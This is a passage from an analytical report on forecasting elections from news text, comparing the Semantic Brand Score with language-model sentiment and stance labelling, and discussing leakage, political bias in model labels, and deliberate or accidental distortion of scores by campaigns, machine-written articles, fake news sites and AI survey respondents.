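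Even a single association can be hard to interpret, because the network links a candidate to a word whether the coverage describes support or a lack of it. "Nonwhite" was among the words linked to Buttigieg but not to his rivals. He was struggling to win over Black voters, and reporters often wrote about that weakness, but Fronzetti Colladon and Grippa connect the word with strong support from non-white Democrats.

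Scandal can raise a candidate's score while reducing their support. In the French campaign of 2017, coverage of the conservative François Fillon spiked over allegations that members of his family had held fictitious jobs, while his poll numbers fell. A score share would have counted the scandal in his favour. Bursts of attention also distort measures of support on social media. *Synchronization between media followers and political supporters during an election process* (2025) labels users as supporters based on whose messages they retweet. When it updated these labels weekly, some candidates gained supporters and immediately lost them, because one burst of online attention had briefly increased the retweets.

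### Why Berlusconi's score was too high

Silvio Berlusconi led the scores in 2018 although his party came fourth. Fronzetti Colladon suggests that Berlusconi's media companies may have given him extra exposure, which is plausible, but other explanations are possible.

Berlusconi had been prime minister three times and was famous well beyond politics. He was also campaigning while a tax fraud conviction barred him from office, which was itself news, so even outlets he did not own had good reason to write about him. The forecast was also more than ten points too high for the right-wing alliance as a whole. Forza Italia, the League and Brothers of Italy had a combined forecast of 50.1% and an adjusted result of 39.5%. Journalists using Berlusconi's name to mean the whole alliance would not explain this, because that would have raised his score at his allies' expense and left the combined forecast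 about right.

An analyst can test the ownership explanation by scoring the candidate separately in his own outlets and in everyone else's. If the excess appears only in his own outlets, ownership explains it, and removing them or giving them less weight would correct the forecast. If it appears everywhere, the cause is fame, and a correction for media owners would miss other celebrities who own no outlets. Fronzetti Colladon does not report such a comparison.

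Trump's case shows how hard a general correction would be. He too was a celebrity with far more coverage than his rivals, and he won the nomination. The score alone can't distinguish a famous candidate voters want from one they have tired of.

### People who are not in the text

Fronzetti Colladon and Grippa present text analysis as a possible answer to "pollster fatigue", voters' growing reluctance to take pollsters' calls. Text analysis requires no calls, but it does not recover the opinions of the people who refuse them. Pollsters can partly correct for missing groups by weighting, but a news corpus has no respondents to weight. A person who never speaks to a reporter and always votes the same way may not be represented in it at all.

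Social media adds other voices to the news, but it isn't an independent check. *Road to the White House* (2020) applied Granger tests to news and Twitter during the 2020 American primaries, with delays of up to 24 hours. Each helped to predict the other, and the evidence was stronger for news predicting Twitter. If both give the same forecast, it may be because they cover the same story.

Coverage also doesn't show who will vote. If 52% of adults prefer candidate A and 48% prefer B, but only 60% of A's supporters vote compared with 70% of B's, B wins with 51.9% of the vote. Pollsters also find turnout difficult to predict, but they can ask people whether they intend to vote and whether they voted last time. In Rome, over 114,000 fewer people voted in the second round than in the first, and the scores could not show whose supporters had stayed at home.

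A single score also hides differences between regions, age groups and classes. An analyst can compute separate scores from local newspapers, but these describe the local press and not its readers. And news leaves out much of what happens in a campaign, such as doorstep conversations, which are rarely reported. Johann, Kleinen-von Königslöw and colleagues linked media content to survey data and found that personal canvassing by parties was especially likely to change voters' preferences.

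Voters' reasons for a choice are just as hard to read from the text. In the 2016 referendum, the scores correctly showed that Matteo Renzi was central to the debate, but not whether he was helping his side. Fronzetti Colladon had to turn to survey research, which suggested that a majority might have accepted the content of the reform and that Renzi's decision to stake his job on it was a mistake.

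### What polls do not ask

Advocates of text analysis can reply that polls also miss things, because pollsters choose the questions in advance. A standard question about voting intention in November 2019 would have shown Biden ahead but revealed nothing about Burisma. The word network showed the connection between the two without anyone having to specify it beforehand.

In Albanese and colleagues' study, the topics of the articles were more informative about movements in the polls than the overall tone was, and the software found those topics without a list from the researchers. Using their network, Fronzetti Colladon and Grippa found that the coverage described Warren, Sanders and Buttigieg in similar words, and they suggest that voters might have trouble telling the three apart. They also found that foreign news, such as the protests in Hong Kong and the unrest in Bolivia, had hardly any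 connection with the four candidates.

These findings are about coverage, and any claim about voters still needs a survey. A pollster could ask Democrats whether they had heard of Burisma, whether it made them less likely to choose Biden, and whether they could name a policy on which Warren and Sanders disagreed. Pollsters could draw such questions from the news text, including some that nobody would have thought of in the summer.

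News also covers a narrow range of issues. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* cites research finding that only 10% of 2016 election coverage discussed the candidates' policy positions. Campaign reporters may seldom mention an issue that decides someone's vote, such as hospital waiting times, so an issue's absence from the network is weak evidence that voters don't care about it.

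## Adding tone and reading texts with language models

A Semantic Brand Score rises whether journalists praise a candidate or report the candidate's arrest. To measure approval as well as attention, an analyst can score the words around the candidate's name as pleasant or unpleasant. A more ambitious method is to judge whether each passage favours the candidate. Language models have made this practical for thousands of articles, but they have also introduced a new way for tests to go wrong.

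### Scoring tone with word lists

Sentiment analysis measures whether the language of a text is positive or negative. Its simplest form uses a list of words with a score for each. *Sentiment and structure in word co-occurrence networks on Twitter* (Fudolig, Alshaabi and colleagues, 2021) uses a list called labMT, for which people rated more than 10,000 words from 1 (least happy) to 9 (happiest), with 5 as neutral.

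To score a candidate, the program keeps every sentence that contains the candidate's name, averages the word scores in each sentence, and averages the sentence scores. It scores each sentence separately because an article may praise Rossi in one paragraph and attack Bianchi in the next, and a single score for the article would give both candidates the same tone.

Word lists can mislead because they measure how pleasant the subject is. Suppose a simple list gives unpleasant words −1 and pleasant words +1. The sentence "Rossi met relatives of the victims killed in Tuesday's flood" scores −3 because of "victims", "killed" and "flood", although the report is neutral and some readers may think better of Rossi for going. "Rossi enjoyed a luxury holiday with friends during the strike" has four pleasant words and one unpleasant one, so it scores +3 even though it could hurt Rossi's campaign.

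These errors do not cancel out over a campaign. A sitting mayor appears in more reports about floods, crime and strikes than a challenger, because dealing with them is the mayor's job. A word list therefore tends to give incumbents lower tone scores. Comparing the tone of each sentence with that of other sentences on the same subject that don't name the candidate, and using only the difference, partly corrects this.

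Word lists also give some words scores that don't fit their context. In labMT, "emails" has a positive score, although in 2016 the word usually referred to a scandal about Hillary Clinton. "Bill" scores 3.64, probably because raters thought of an invoice, but in the tweets it referred to her husband. Fudolig and colleagues also found "love" and "great" used sarcastically in hostile tweets.

### Pleasant words and the word network

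The network itself might indicate tone, if some names were linked mostly to unpleasant words and others to pleasant ones. Fudolig and colleagues looked for such a relationship in 14,444 tweets from the 2016 American campaign. Half contained the hashtag #imwithher, used by Clinton's supporters, and half #crookedhillary, used by her opponents. They linked every pair of words that appeared in the same tweet and gave each word its happiness score.

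Happy words did not have clearly more or fewer links than unhappy ones, and words showed no clear tendency to appear beside words of similar happiness. On a scale from 0 (no such tendency) to 1 (words link only to others with the same score), all the values were between 0.006 and 0.031. Most words are close to neutral, so happy and unhappy words both have mostly neutral neighbours. Randomly shuffling the scores among the words gave similar results.

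Clusters of words were more informative. Fudolig and colleagues removed very common words and links that could easily have arisen by chance, then grouped the remaining words that were closely linked. One group was about voting, another about the Clinton scandals ("wikileaks", "benghazi", "podesta"), and another about the rape allegations against Bill Clinton. The average happiness of each group matched its theme. The method also found a hostile group in the #imwithher tweets, because opponents had hijacked the hashtag.

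For the SBS, this suggests that averaging the happiness scores of the words linked to a candidate's name would produce a weak signal. Fudolig and colleagues didn't test this directly, because they removed the names of Clinton and Trump, which had so many links that they hid the finer structure. Grouping the words first looks more promising, and Fronzetti Colladon and Grippa used this approach to separate Biden's impeachment coverage from coverage of the primaries. But somebody who followed the campaign still has to interpret the groups. For example, a word list would score "nasty" as unpleasant, but Clinton's supporters had adopted Trump's phrase "nasty woman" as a slogan.

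### Asking whether a passage favours a candidate

Stance detection means judging whether a text is for or against something in particular. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) gives the example "Romney will be a terrible president", written about the 2012 election. The language is negative, but the writer probably favours Barack Obama, whom the sentence doesn't mention.

Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, defines stance as how a person would answer a proposition, and sentiment as positive or negative emotion. The two can conflict. "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" expresses positive emotion and opposition to Trump. "I'm voting for Joe Biden" has a clear stance but no emotional words, and could come from an enthusiast or from someone who sees Biden as the least bad choice.

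Better sentiment analysis would not close this gap. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (2016) tested how well one could infer stance from perfect sentiment labels, supplied by people, and from whether the opinion was about the person in question. The inferred stances scored 61 out of 100 on one measure of accuracy for tweets about that person, but only 16 for tweets about somebody else.

Stance is harder to identify in news than in most tweets because a reporter may not show one. "Bianchi called Rossi a thief" tells us what Bianchi thinks, but not what the reporter thinks. Even on social media, according to *PolitiSky24* (2025), a dataset of Bluesky posts, labels typically go wrong when users pass on favourable news about a politician without supporting that politician, as journalists do every day.

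The analyst therefore has to decide whose opinion to measure, and the choice depends on why coverage is expected to match votes. If coverage sways voters, the analyst should ask whether the passage would make a reader think better of Rossi. If popular candidates attract coverage, it may be more useful to ask whether the people quoted support Rossi. The answer about readers is harder to check, since a Rossi voter and a Bianchi voter can disagree about the same paragraph's effect.

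Some passages are ambiguous without knowledge from outside the text. Burnham describes two tweets backing the television network Univision, which had fallen out with Trump. One was labelled as against Trump and the other as neutral, apparently because the people labelling the second had not heard of the quarrel. In his test data, human coders disagreed on 19.5% of texts that named Trump and 34% of those that did not. Using only passages that name the candidate makes the labels more reliable but misses references such as "the mayor".

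### From a prompt to a vote share

Language models can read political texts well. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (2026), a post from the *American Journal of Political Science*, describes a study in which models read party manifestos and scored the parties' positions on six issues. The scores typically correlated with those from expert surveys at 0.87 to 0.92. News is a harder test, because parties write manifestos to make their positions plain. *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection* (2025) notes that there is relatively little research on the stance of whole news articles.

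The analyst first divides the articles into short passages, since a long passage may favour Rossi on taxes but damage him on schools. Burnham recommends single sentences unless the texts have natural segments, such as the opening paragraph of a news story. He also warns against stemming words or removing stop-words, which usually makes language models less accurate. An analyst who wants both a network score and stance labels therefore has to keep the original text as well as the stripped version.

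The prompt then states the question, the permitted answers and the rules for awkward cases. A prompt might read, "Would a typical reader think better or worse of Rossi after reading this passage? Answer better, worse or neither. Ignore whether the events themselves are sad. Treat an opponent's accusation as worse." The analyst sets the model's randomness to its minimum and records the exact model version that produced the labels.

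Hiding politicians' real names from the model is safer. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put the names of 1,319 politicians into the same 450 sentences from European news and asked seven models for the sentiment towards the person named. The correct label did not depend on the name, but in each of the six languages tested, every model changed some labels when the name changed. The models gave more positive labels to politicians of the left and centre, and more negative ones to those of the right and far right. Larger models had stronger biases. If the same held in Italian, a model used to forecast the 2018 election would have scored some sentences lower with Matteo Salvini's or Giorgia Meloni's name in them than with Pietro Grasso's.

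Replacing the names with invented but plausible ones reduced the inconsistency without removing it, and in most cases slightly improved accuracy. However, it can hide information that the model needs, as in the Univision example. Including the newspaper's name also calls for caution. In the tests reported in *The explanation makes sense* (2026), adding the source to the prompt raised the accuracy of GPT models' labels on news excerpts from below 60% to an average of 68%. This helps if the aim is to classify articles, but it suggests that the labels partly reflected the outlet's reputation, whereas an analyst comparing candidates needs a judgement of the passage itself.

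The analyst then checks the model's labels against human ones. Two people label a few hundred random passages without seeing the model's answers, and a third settles their disagreements. The analyst should report accuracy separately for each candidate, because uneven errors distort the candidates' shares the most. Suppose Rossi and Bianchi each have 100 favourable passages, and the model finds 90 of Rossi's but only 70 of Bianchi's. It has found 80% overall, but its counts turn a tie into a 56% to 44% lead for Rossi. If it had missed 20 for each candidate, the shares would still have been equal.

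Finally, the analyst has to turn the labels into a forecast, and there is no established rule for that. Suppose a week of news contains 500 passages about Rossi, of which 150 are favourable, 250 unfavourable and 100 neither. It also contains 200 passages about Bianchi, of which 80 are favourable, 40 unfavourable and 80 neither.

| Rule for dividing the vote | Rossi | Bianchi |
|---|---|---|
| All passages | 71% | 29% |
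| Favourable passages only | 65% | 35% |
| Favourable minus unfavourable | 167% | −67% |
| Favourable divided by unfavourable | 23% | 77% |

Subtraction gives impossible shares, as standardised scores can. Division avoids this but leaves out attention, so a candidate with two favourable passages and one unfavourable one would do as well as Bianchi. The other two rules put Rossi far ahead despite his bad press. Only results from past elections could show how much weight tone deserves, and those are as scarce here as they are for calibrating the SBS. Until enough of them are available, the tone figures are more useful as a warning printed beside the score share than as part of the formula.

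### Tests on the 2024 American election

The crudest way to use a language model is to give it no texts and ask what voters think. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) tested this approach on the 2024 presidential race, using data from *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), which put the same questions to a dozen models almost every day. In one question, each model had to predict what percentage of voters in an exit poll would say they viewed Kamala Harris or Donald Trump favourably or unfavourably. Parikh and colleagues compared the answers with five ordinary polls taken between July and October.

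All nine model set-ups that gave usable answers overestimated Harris's favourability, by 10 to 40 percentage points. The median estimate was about 60%, and two models put it well above 80%, while the polls showed opinion almost evenly divided. For Trump, the errors were mostly 5 to 10 points, and their direction depended on the poll. Averaging the answers over seven days did not help, and internet access did not consistently improve them. Many models also repeated the same figure for days, so they could hardly have followed a change in opinion.

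The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may do better. The study also didn't give them a fixed set of articles to read, so its results are weak evidence about stance detection. They do show the risk of asking a model for a number and assuming the answer reflects public opinion.

Budzynska and Gajewska downloaded 87 discussions from June to October 2024 on r/politics, a Reddit forum, and kept the 101,482 sentences that named a candidate. A smaller language model, trained for the task, labelled each sentence as supporting the candidate's character, attacking it or doing neither. On test data from Twitter and Reddit, the model scored 0.758 out of 1 on a measure that gives the three labels equal weight.

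The way they turned these labels into a prediction is less convincing. Throughout the campaign, forum users expressed more distrust and less trust towards Trump than towards Harris. They then measured how trust changed from week to week, and decided that this could not identify a winner. So they created another measure, the weekly change in the ratio of trust to distrust. It was stable for Trump and falling for Harris, so they predicted that Trump would win. The same labels could have supported either candidate or neither, depending on the formula. The forum's users were also not a representative sample of the electorate.

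*Using GPT Models for Qualitative and Quantitative News Analytics* (Pavlyshenko, 2024) is the closest attempt to feed dated news to a model. Pavlyshenko searched Google for pages naming both candidates in five half-month periods from 1 August to 15 October 2024, and gave the 436 pages to GPT-4o. For each period, the model produced summaries, sentiment scores and each candidate's probability of winning. Harris's probability was between 50% and 52.5% in every period. Pavlyshenko says his main goal was not to predict the election, and probabilities this close to 50% would have been hard to prove wrong.

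They may also have come partly from polls. The model's October summary described Harris as "leading in some polls" and listed "poll momentum" as a reason for favouring her. Campaign news includes poll results, so unless the analyst deletes those sentences, agreement between a language model and the polls provides very little independent confirmation. Polls affect the SBS only indirectly, because journalists give more attention to whoever is ahead.

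In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch (2025) report a much better result with posts by voters. They collected tweets during the 2020 presidential campaign and later had GPT-3.5 read recent posts from each account to estimate the user's characteristics, including age, income, education and vote. A statistical model then adjusted for groups over-represented on Twitter, much as pollsters do. They report state-level estimates about as accurate as those of the polling aggregator FiveThirtyEight.

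They also had 2,492 online workers label 4,459 of the same accounts. The model's labels for the 2020 vote produced much the same totals as the workers' labels, but its income labels did not. In a sample of 1,000 people, replacing the workers with the model would have moved about 590 more users into the top bracket, above $100,000. Such errors matter because the adjustment depends on knowing who the users are.

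Apart from asking outright, all these methods start from texts written during the campaign. To simulate voters, researchers instead give a model a description of a person and have it guess how that person would vote. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, did this for the 2021 Czech parliamentary election, using the profiles of 3,880 survey respondents. Each prompt, in Czech, described one respondent's age, education, district, income and a few other characteristics. The model returned a probability of voting and a probability for each party, and the researchers added these up. The best models had an MAE of about 2.5 points, similar to that of good polls. Other simulations have done worse. Verasight's simulated respondents had missed Trump's approval rating by about 4 points overall and by more than 10 within subgroups, according to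 the survey firm's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*. Semafor's *AI startup Aaru defends using artificial intelligence for polling* reports that Aaru, which feeds news to its simulated voters, predicted a narrow Harris victory in 2024. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* makes the basic objection that simulations, unlike polls, gather no new data.

### Models trained after the vote

Neruda and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 directly for the result of the 2021 election, without any profiles. Its MAE was 0.5 points, far lower than the simulation's. The model's training data ran to June 2024, so it almost certainly included the published result.

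This is leakage, where information from after the forecast date gets into the forecast. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes it with two dates, the supposed date of the forecast and the date the model's training data end. If the vote falls between them, the model may recall the result instead of working it out. Neruda and colleagues acknowledge this and present their work as a method for exploring what models have absorbed, not as a forecast. Because of the leakage, the simulation's error of 2.5 points cannot show how well the method would do before an election.

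Leakage is harder to spot when the model only labels passages. Suppose it is given a report from May 2016 about a half-empty square at a Virginia Raggi rally. A reader at the time might have called it bad news for her. A model with her victory in its training data might label it "neither", and a small bias like this across thousands of passages would make the forecast look more accurate than it should. Replacing real names with invented ones helps, but it is not enough if the passage also mentions Rome, the Five Star Movement and the date.

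Telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date does not work reliably. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models cannot dependably identify which parts of their knowledge date from before the cutoff.

The articles can also leak later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 forecasting questions with known answers and searched Google for pages dated before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41%, at least one revealed the answer. Some publishers had updated an old page without changing its date. In other cases, the article contained no later information, but a list of related stories beside it included recent headlines.

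They then measured how much this helped a model on 93 yes-or-no questions, using the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so perfect forecasts score 0 and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with clean pages, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 0.108 with pages containing major leaks.

Pavlyshenko's data seem to contain a leak of this kind. The model's summary for 1 to 15 August mentions Trump calling 6 January "a day of love", a remark he made at a televised event in mid-October. The leak did little harm here because the election was still to come, but the same collection method would ruin a test on a past vote. A word network built from such pages would have the same problem. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using copies of pages saved at the time.

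Researchers can avoid leakage by choosing a model whose training data end before the vote, as *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (2024) did for the 2024 American election. They can also check for leakage by asking the model for the result, as Neruda and colleagues did. A nearly perfect answer shows that the test is contaminated, but a poor one does not rule it out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) regards questions about the future as the ideal test, which is another reason to publish forecasts in advance.

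For Italy, this rules out most of the easy tests. Current models' training data includes the results of the four original votes and their successors from 2020 to 2022. A researcher can still run the SBS on all these votes, because counting words and finding shortest paths doesn't require knowing who won.

### What the network score still offers

The network score also has the practical advantage of being reproducible. Anyone with the same articles, program and settings will get the same score in ten years. Burnham rates generative language models low on reproducibility, and a company can change or withdraw a model that analysts use over the internet. Storing a downloadable model solves much of this problem, but requires suitable hardware.

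An analyst can also inspect each step of the network calculation. If Berlusconi's score looks too high, the analyst can list the words linked to his name, find the articles behind each link, remove those articles and recalculate the score. When a language model labels the stance of a passage, the analyst can read the passage and disagree with the label, but cannot trace how the model chose it. The analyst can ask the model for an explanation, but the explanation may not describe what determined the label.

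Cost is a weaker argument against language models than it used to be. Companies charge by the token, which is a word fragment. If each of the 17,678 referendum articles, cut to its opening and combined with the prompt, came to 500 tokens, the total would be about 8.8 million tokens, or roughly nine dollars at one dollar per million. The larger expense is paying people to check the labels. The SBS avoids that expense because it does not involve judging what a passage means.

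No published study appears to have run the two methods on the same articles and compared both with an election result. This would be simple to set up for the next suitable vote. An analyst could calculate each candidate's share of mentions, SBS share and share of favourable passages from the same articles, then compare all three, along with the last polls, with the result. If the share of favourable passages predicted the result no better than the share of mentions, reading for tone would not have been worth the effort.

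A language model might be more useful for deciding which passages are about the election. The African study used one to remove irrelevant text before calculating the SBS. In Biden's case, a model could have picked out the impeachment reports. People can check relevance labels more easily than tone labels, and the network calculation stays the same.

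## How scores can be distorted, by accident or on purpose

A candidate's score share can rise by ten points in a week even if no voter has changed sides. This may happen by accident, such as when an illness fills the news or the database changes. Campaigns can also raise a score deliberately by getting the candidate's name into the right texts.

### Illness, office and a changing database

Suppose Rossi and Bianchi are running for mayor, and Rossi goes into hospital. That week's news mentions Rossi 600 times, 250 of them in reports about the illness, and Bianchi 400 times. Rossi therefore gets 60% of the mentions. To see how much of this share comes from the illness, the analyst can list the words newly linked to Rossi's name that week, such as "hospital" and "surgery", remove the articles that contain several of them, and rebuild the network. If this removes all 250 illness mentions and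 no mentions of Bianchi, Rossi has 350 of the remaining 750, or 47%.

Removing only Rossi's biggest story is unfair, because removing any candidate's biggest story lowers that candidate's count. The analyst should remove each candidate's biggest story. If Bianchi's accounted for 100 mentions, Rossi has 350 of the remaining 650, or 54%. Taking the median of the last four weekly shares also reduces the effect of news about a short illness. The median does little about a trial, which returns to the news at every hearing, and it makes the forecast slower to show real changes.

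A candidate who holds office is in the news for reasons unrelated to the election. One check is to score the same names in the same outlets over the same weeks a year earlier, when nobody was campaigning. If the mayor had 70% of the mentions then and has 72% now, most of the score comes from holding office. Subtracting the whole earlier share would overcorrect, since holding office also wins votes. No sitting mayor ran in Rome in 2016, so the accurate forecast for the second round did not test this problem. The 2021 election would test it, because Virginia Raggi ran as the sitting mayor and finished fourth.

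Changes to the news database can also distort scores. Suppose Rossi and Bianchi each have 500 mentions a week, and the database then adds a chain of local papers with 210 mentions of Rossi and 90 of Bianchi. Rossi's share rises from 50% to 54.6%, although no newspaper has changed its coverage. Recomputing every week's score using only the outlets present throughout the campaign removes this distortion, so if the rise disappears, the change in the database caused it.

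### Raising a score on purpose

Every part of the SBS is measured from text, so campaigns can influence it through the text they produce. Getting a name into more articles on more subjects raises prevalence and diversity. Connectivity is harder to plan for, but a few well-placed words can change it a lot.

In the six-word network used earlier to explain the score, Rossi had a betweenness of 6 and Bianchi, whose name appeared only beside "tax", had 0. If Bianchi's campaign gets the fragment "bianchi school" into the news four times, the shortest paths from "tax" and "plan" to "school" and "teacher" run through Bianchi instead of Rossi. Bianchi's betweenness rises to 4 and Rossi's falls to 0. Bianchi's SBS rises from −1.92 to 1.74, and Rossi's falls from 3.00 to −0.42, even though nothing written about Rossi has changed.

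Real networks have many more paths, but connectivity can still change a forecast a lot. If Roberto Giachetti's connectivity in Rome's second round had matched Raggi's and nothing else had changed, his forecast would have been 41.4% instead of 33.4%.

Brand Network Booster, a program by Cancellieri and colleagues, searches for such links. The user chooses a name and a budget, which is the total weight the program may add to the name's links. Each unit of weight is one more co-occurrence. The user can also list rivals whose betweenness must not rise and words to avoid, such as "war" for a toy company.

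The program tries linking the name to each permitted word in turn and finds the smallest added weight that raises betweenness by a worthwhile amount, by default at least 1%. It keeps the best link, preferring one that needs less weight when the gains are similar, and repeats the search with the remaining budget. Checking every combination of links would take far too long, so the program chooses one at a time, which doesn't guarantee the best set.

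Words that raise betweenness do not necessarily win votes. An earlier version of this feature, in software by Fronzetti Colladon and Grippa, picked out "impeachment", "Ukraine" and "said" in its analysis of the Democratic candidates in November 2019. Joe Biden's campaign is unlikely to have wanted more articles linking him to Ukraine.

### The Super Tuesday test

Cancellieri and colleagues tested the program on news from the week before Super Tuesday, 3 March 2020, when Biden overtook Bernie Sanders in the Democratic primaries. They built a network of 1,575 nodes and 20,354 links from 508 articles in six news outlets, and asked how Biden could raise his connectivity. They ran it with fifteen budgets, from 100 to 1,500 units. Up to 600 units, the program most often suggested "South Carolina", the state whose primary Biden had just won. With larger budgets it suggested "state" and "election".

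They then barred the program from raising the betweenness of any of Biden's rivals, and it found no solution above 200 units. When they allowed small increases, it suggested the same words as before. Most rivals lost connectivity in these runs, but Amy Klobuchar gained 0.15% on average in those that suggested "South Carolina".

Cancellieri and colleagues say events later validated the advice. They decided in advance that "South Carolina" was the answer to look for, which is better than finding a meaning for whatever word came out. But Biden won South Carolina on 29 February, and the articles ran from 25 February to 2 March. The news was already full of his victory, so the program may just have picked out the main story of the week.

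The test also covered only Biden. If the program had suggested "South Carolina" for Sanders too, the word would have reflected what was central to the news that week, not what could help a particular candidate. The program was maximising betweenness, and Biden's revival had other likely causes. He had won votes in South Carolina, and Pete Buttigieg and Klobuchar left the race and endorsed him just before Super Tuesday. The test therefore doesn't show that putting "Biden" near "South Carolina" more often would have helped him.

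The budgets are also large. A budget of 600 units adds 600 co-occurrences to a collection of 508 articles, or more than one per article. No campaign could arrange that in *The New York Times* and the *Financial Times* within a week. A better test would be to publish the program's advice for every candidate before several primaries, have campaigns follow it in randomly chosen areas but not in others, and compare the votes.

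### When campaigns aim at the score

Even if the advice wins no votes, it could ruin the forecast. Suppose candidates with a score share of 60% have usually won about 60% of the vote. A candidate with 50% support then pays for enough text to raise their score share to 60%. The forecast is now ten points too high, and its past accuracy makes people more likely to believe it. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to influence it. The effects might cancel out, but only if every campaign did this equally well.

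Campaigns have little reason to target the SBS today because hardly anyone follows it. That would change if newspapers began quoting it during a poll blackout, when there are no new polls to contradict it. A text signal is most useful during a blackout, so campaigns would also get the most benefit from manipulating it then. One defence is to publish a digital fingerprint of the outlet list and settings, then keep both private until the vote. Once they are released, the fingerprint proves that the analyst did not change them.

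Text that almost nobody reads distorts a candidate's score because it raises the score without giving voters any reason to change their minds. Coverage that a campaign obtains is not always distortion, because a rally that leads to real articles that voters read may also bring votes.

### Machine-written articles

Language models have made such text very easy to produce. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025 (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*). It labelled 5.2% as machine-written and another 3.9% as partly machine-written. The team includes Pangram's makers, but their check on older articles suggests that the detector rarely mislabels human writing. It flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before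 December 2022, when few people had access to language models.

The figures vary widely between outlets. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000, and 9.3% at smaller ones. At *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, it flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of other articles. A forecast for a mayoral race relies on local papers, so it is more exposed than one for a national election. Including opinion pages adds to the risk.

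Machine-written articles probably affect prevalence most, because every mention of a name adds one to the count. Diversity should grow more slowly if the model reuses stock phrases, since these link the name to few new words. But the repetition also lifts chance pairs of words above the pruning threshold, as duplicate agency copy does. Software that looks for copied text will miss articles that say the same thing in different words.

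Invented details also create false links. Russell and colleagues found at least one fabricated or wrong claim in 41 of 100 articles labelled machine-written and 5 of 100 labelled human. A made-up quotation can link a candidate to a subject the candidate never mentioned. Pruning removes the link if it occurs once, but not if other sites repeat it. An analyst can test for all these effects by recomputing the scores without the flagged articles.

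### Sites built to plant stories

Some people build websites to influence elections. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a covert Russian network that set up more than 300 sites in 2025, most posing as news outlets. The sites included 94 aimed at Germany around its February election and at least 141 aimed at France. Of 35 sites made for American readers, 29 had only published real news rewritten by a language model. The other six had carried the network's own stories or attracted mentions on social media.

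The rewritten news mainly raises the prevalence of whoever is already in the headlines. The planted stories are fewer but can affect diversity more, because they connect a name to unusual words. One CopyCop site published an unfounded story that the Armenian prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had used French aid money to buy a villa in Marseille. "Villa" and "Marseille" are rare words in Armenian political news, and the later diversity formula gives the most credit for rare neighbours, so the story would have raised Pashinyan's score even though it was meant to damage him.

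American political groups also use imitation news sites. In the 2022 midterm campaign, three political committees paid at least $1.6 million to a network of sites that looked like local news and ran articles supporting their candidates, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Pink slime network gets $1.6M election boost from PACs*. Axios' *National Democrats mimic news sites to influence voters in Colorado* (2022) counted at least 51 sites from Democratic operatives, and campaigns then cited the sites in their advertisements. In 2026, Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* identified at least six run by the Republican group One Nation in states with important Senate races. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports on sites of unknown origin in key House races that ChatGPT was using in its answers.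 An analyst who collects articles with an AI search tool could include some from such sites without noticing.

These reports give the number of sites, but not how many of their articles reach Event Registry or GDELT. Three hundred sites would be a tiny fraction of a database with 150,000 sources, but coverage of a local race is easier to swamp. The corpus for the first round in Rome had about 70 articles a day, so 35 sites publishing two stories a day each would have doubled it. If the sites linked one candidate to a few carefully chosen words, they could affect connectivity more than prevalence.

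Counting only outlets that existed a year before the vote would remove many of these sites. The analyst should use the date the web address was registered, because the sites can backdate their articles. One Nation's *Alaska Navigator* carried an article dated January 2026, but its address was registered on 20 March. This rule is not enough on its own, since Recorded Future found that CopyCop's sites can lie dormant until needed.

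### Fake respondents and false answers

Polls have a similar weakness. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, analyzed seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated that adding between 10 and 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate was ahead. Averaging polls would not solve the problem. In a simulated series of ten polls with 1,500 respondents each, adding fewer than 30 biased answers to five of them turned a narrow lead into a statistical tie.

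These calculations concern close races and aren't evidence that anyone has done this. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood showed an AI agent completing a survey, which is much easier than maintaining a false identity on a panel that tracks its members over time. The distinction is fair, even though one of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it.

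Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, have since tested for AI agents on seven platforms. They first gave their detection tests to 211 people in person, and 2.4% failed at least one of the five most effective tests. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on a service that uses Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The differences between platforms are too large to ignore, although some of those who failed may have been people pasting in answers, and most of the samples had only about 100 respondents.

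The usual motive for sending an AI agent to answer a survey is money. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, describe people who do this for a few dollars and don't care about the results. The agents' answers can still be biased. Without any partisan instruction, Westwood's artificial respondents preferred the Democrat to the Republican for 2028 by 56.3% to 38.3%. If they made up 8% of a sample whose real members were evenly divided, the poll would show a Democratic lead of about 1.4 points.

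Real respondents can also lie, out of embarrassment or to mislead the pollster. If 2% of a sample support A but say they support B, the gap between the candidates moves by four points, twice as much as if they had refused to answer. Tests for fake respondents don't help, because these respondents are human. Lies can also distort a news corpus, because it contains many quotations from politicians and their staff, who have stronger reasons to mislead than most voters do.

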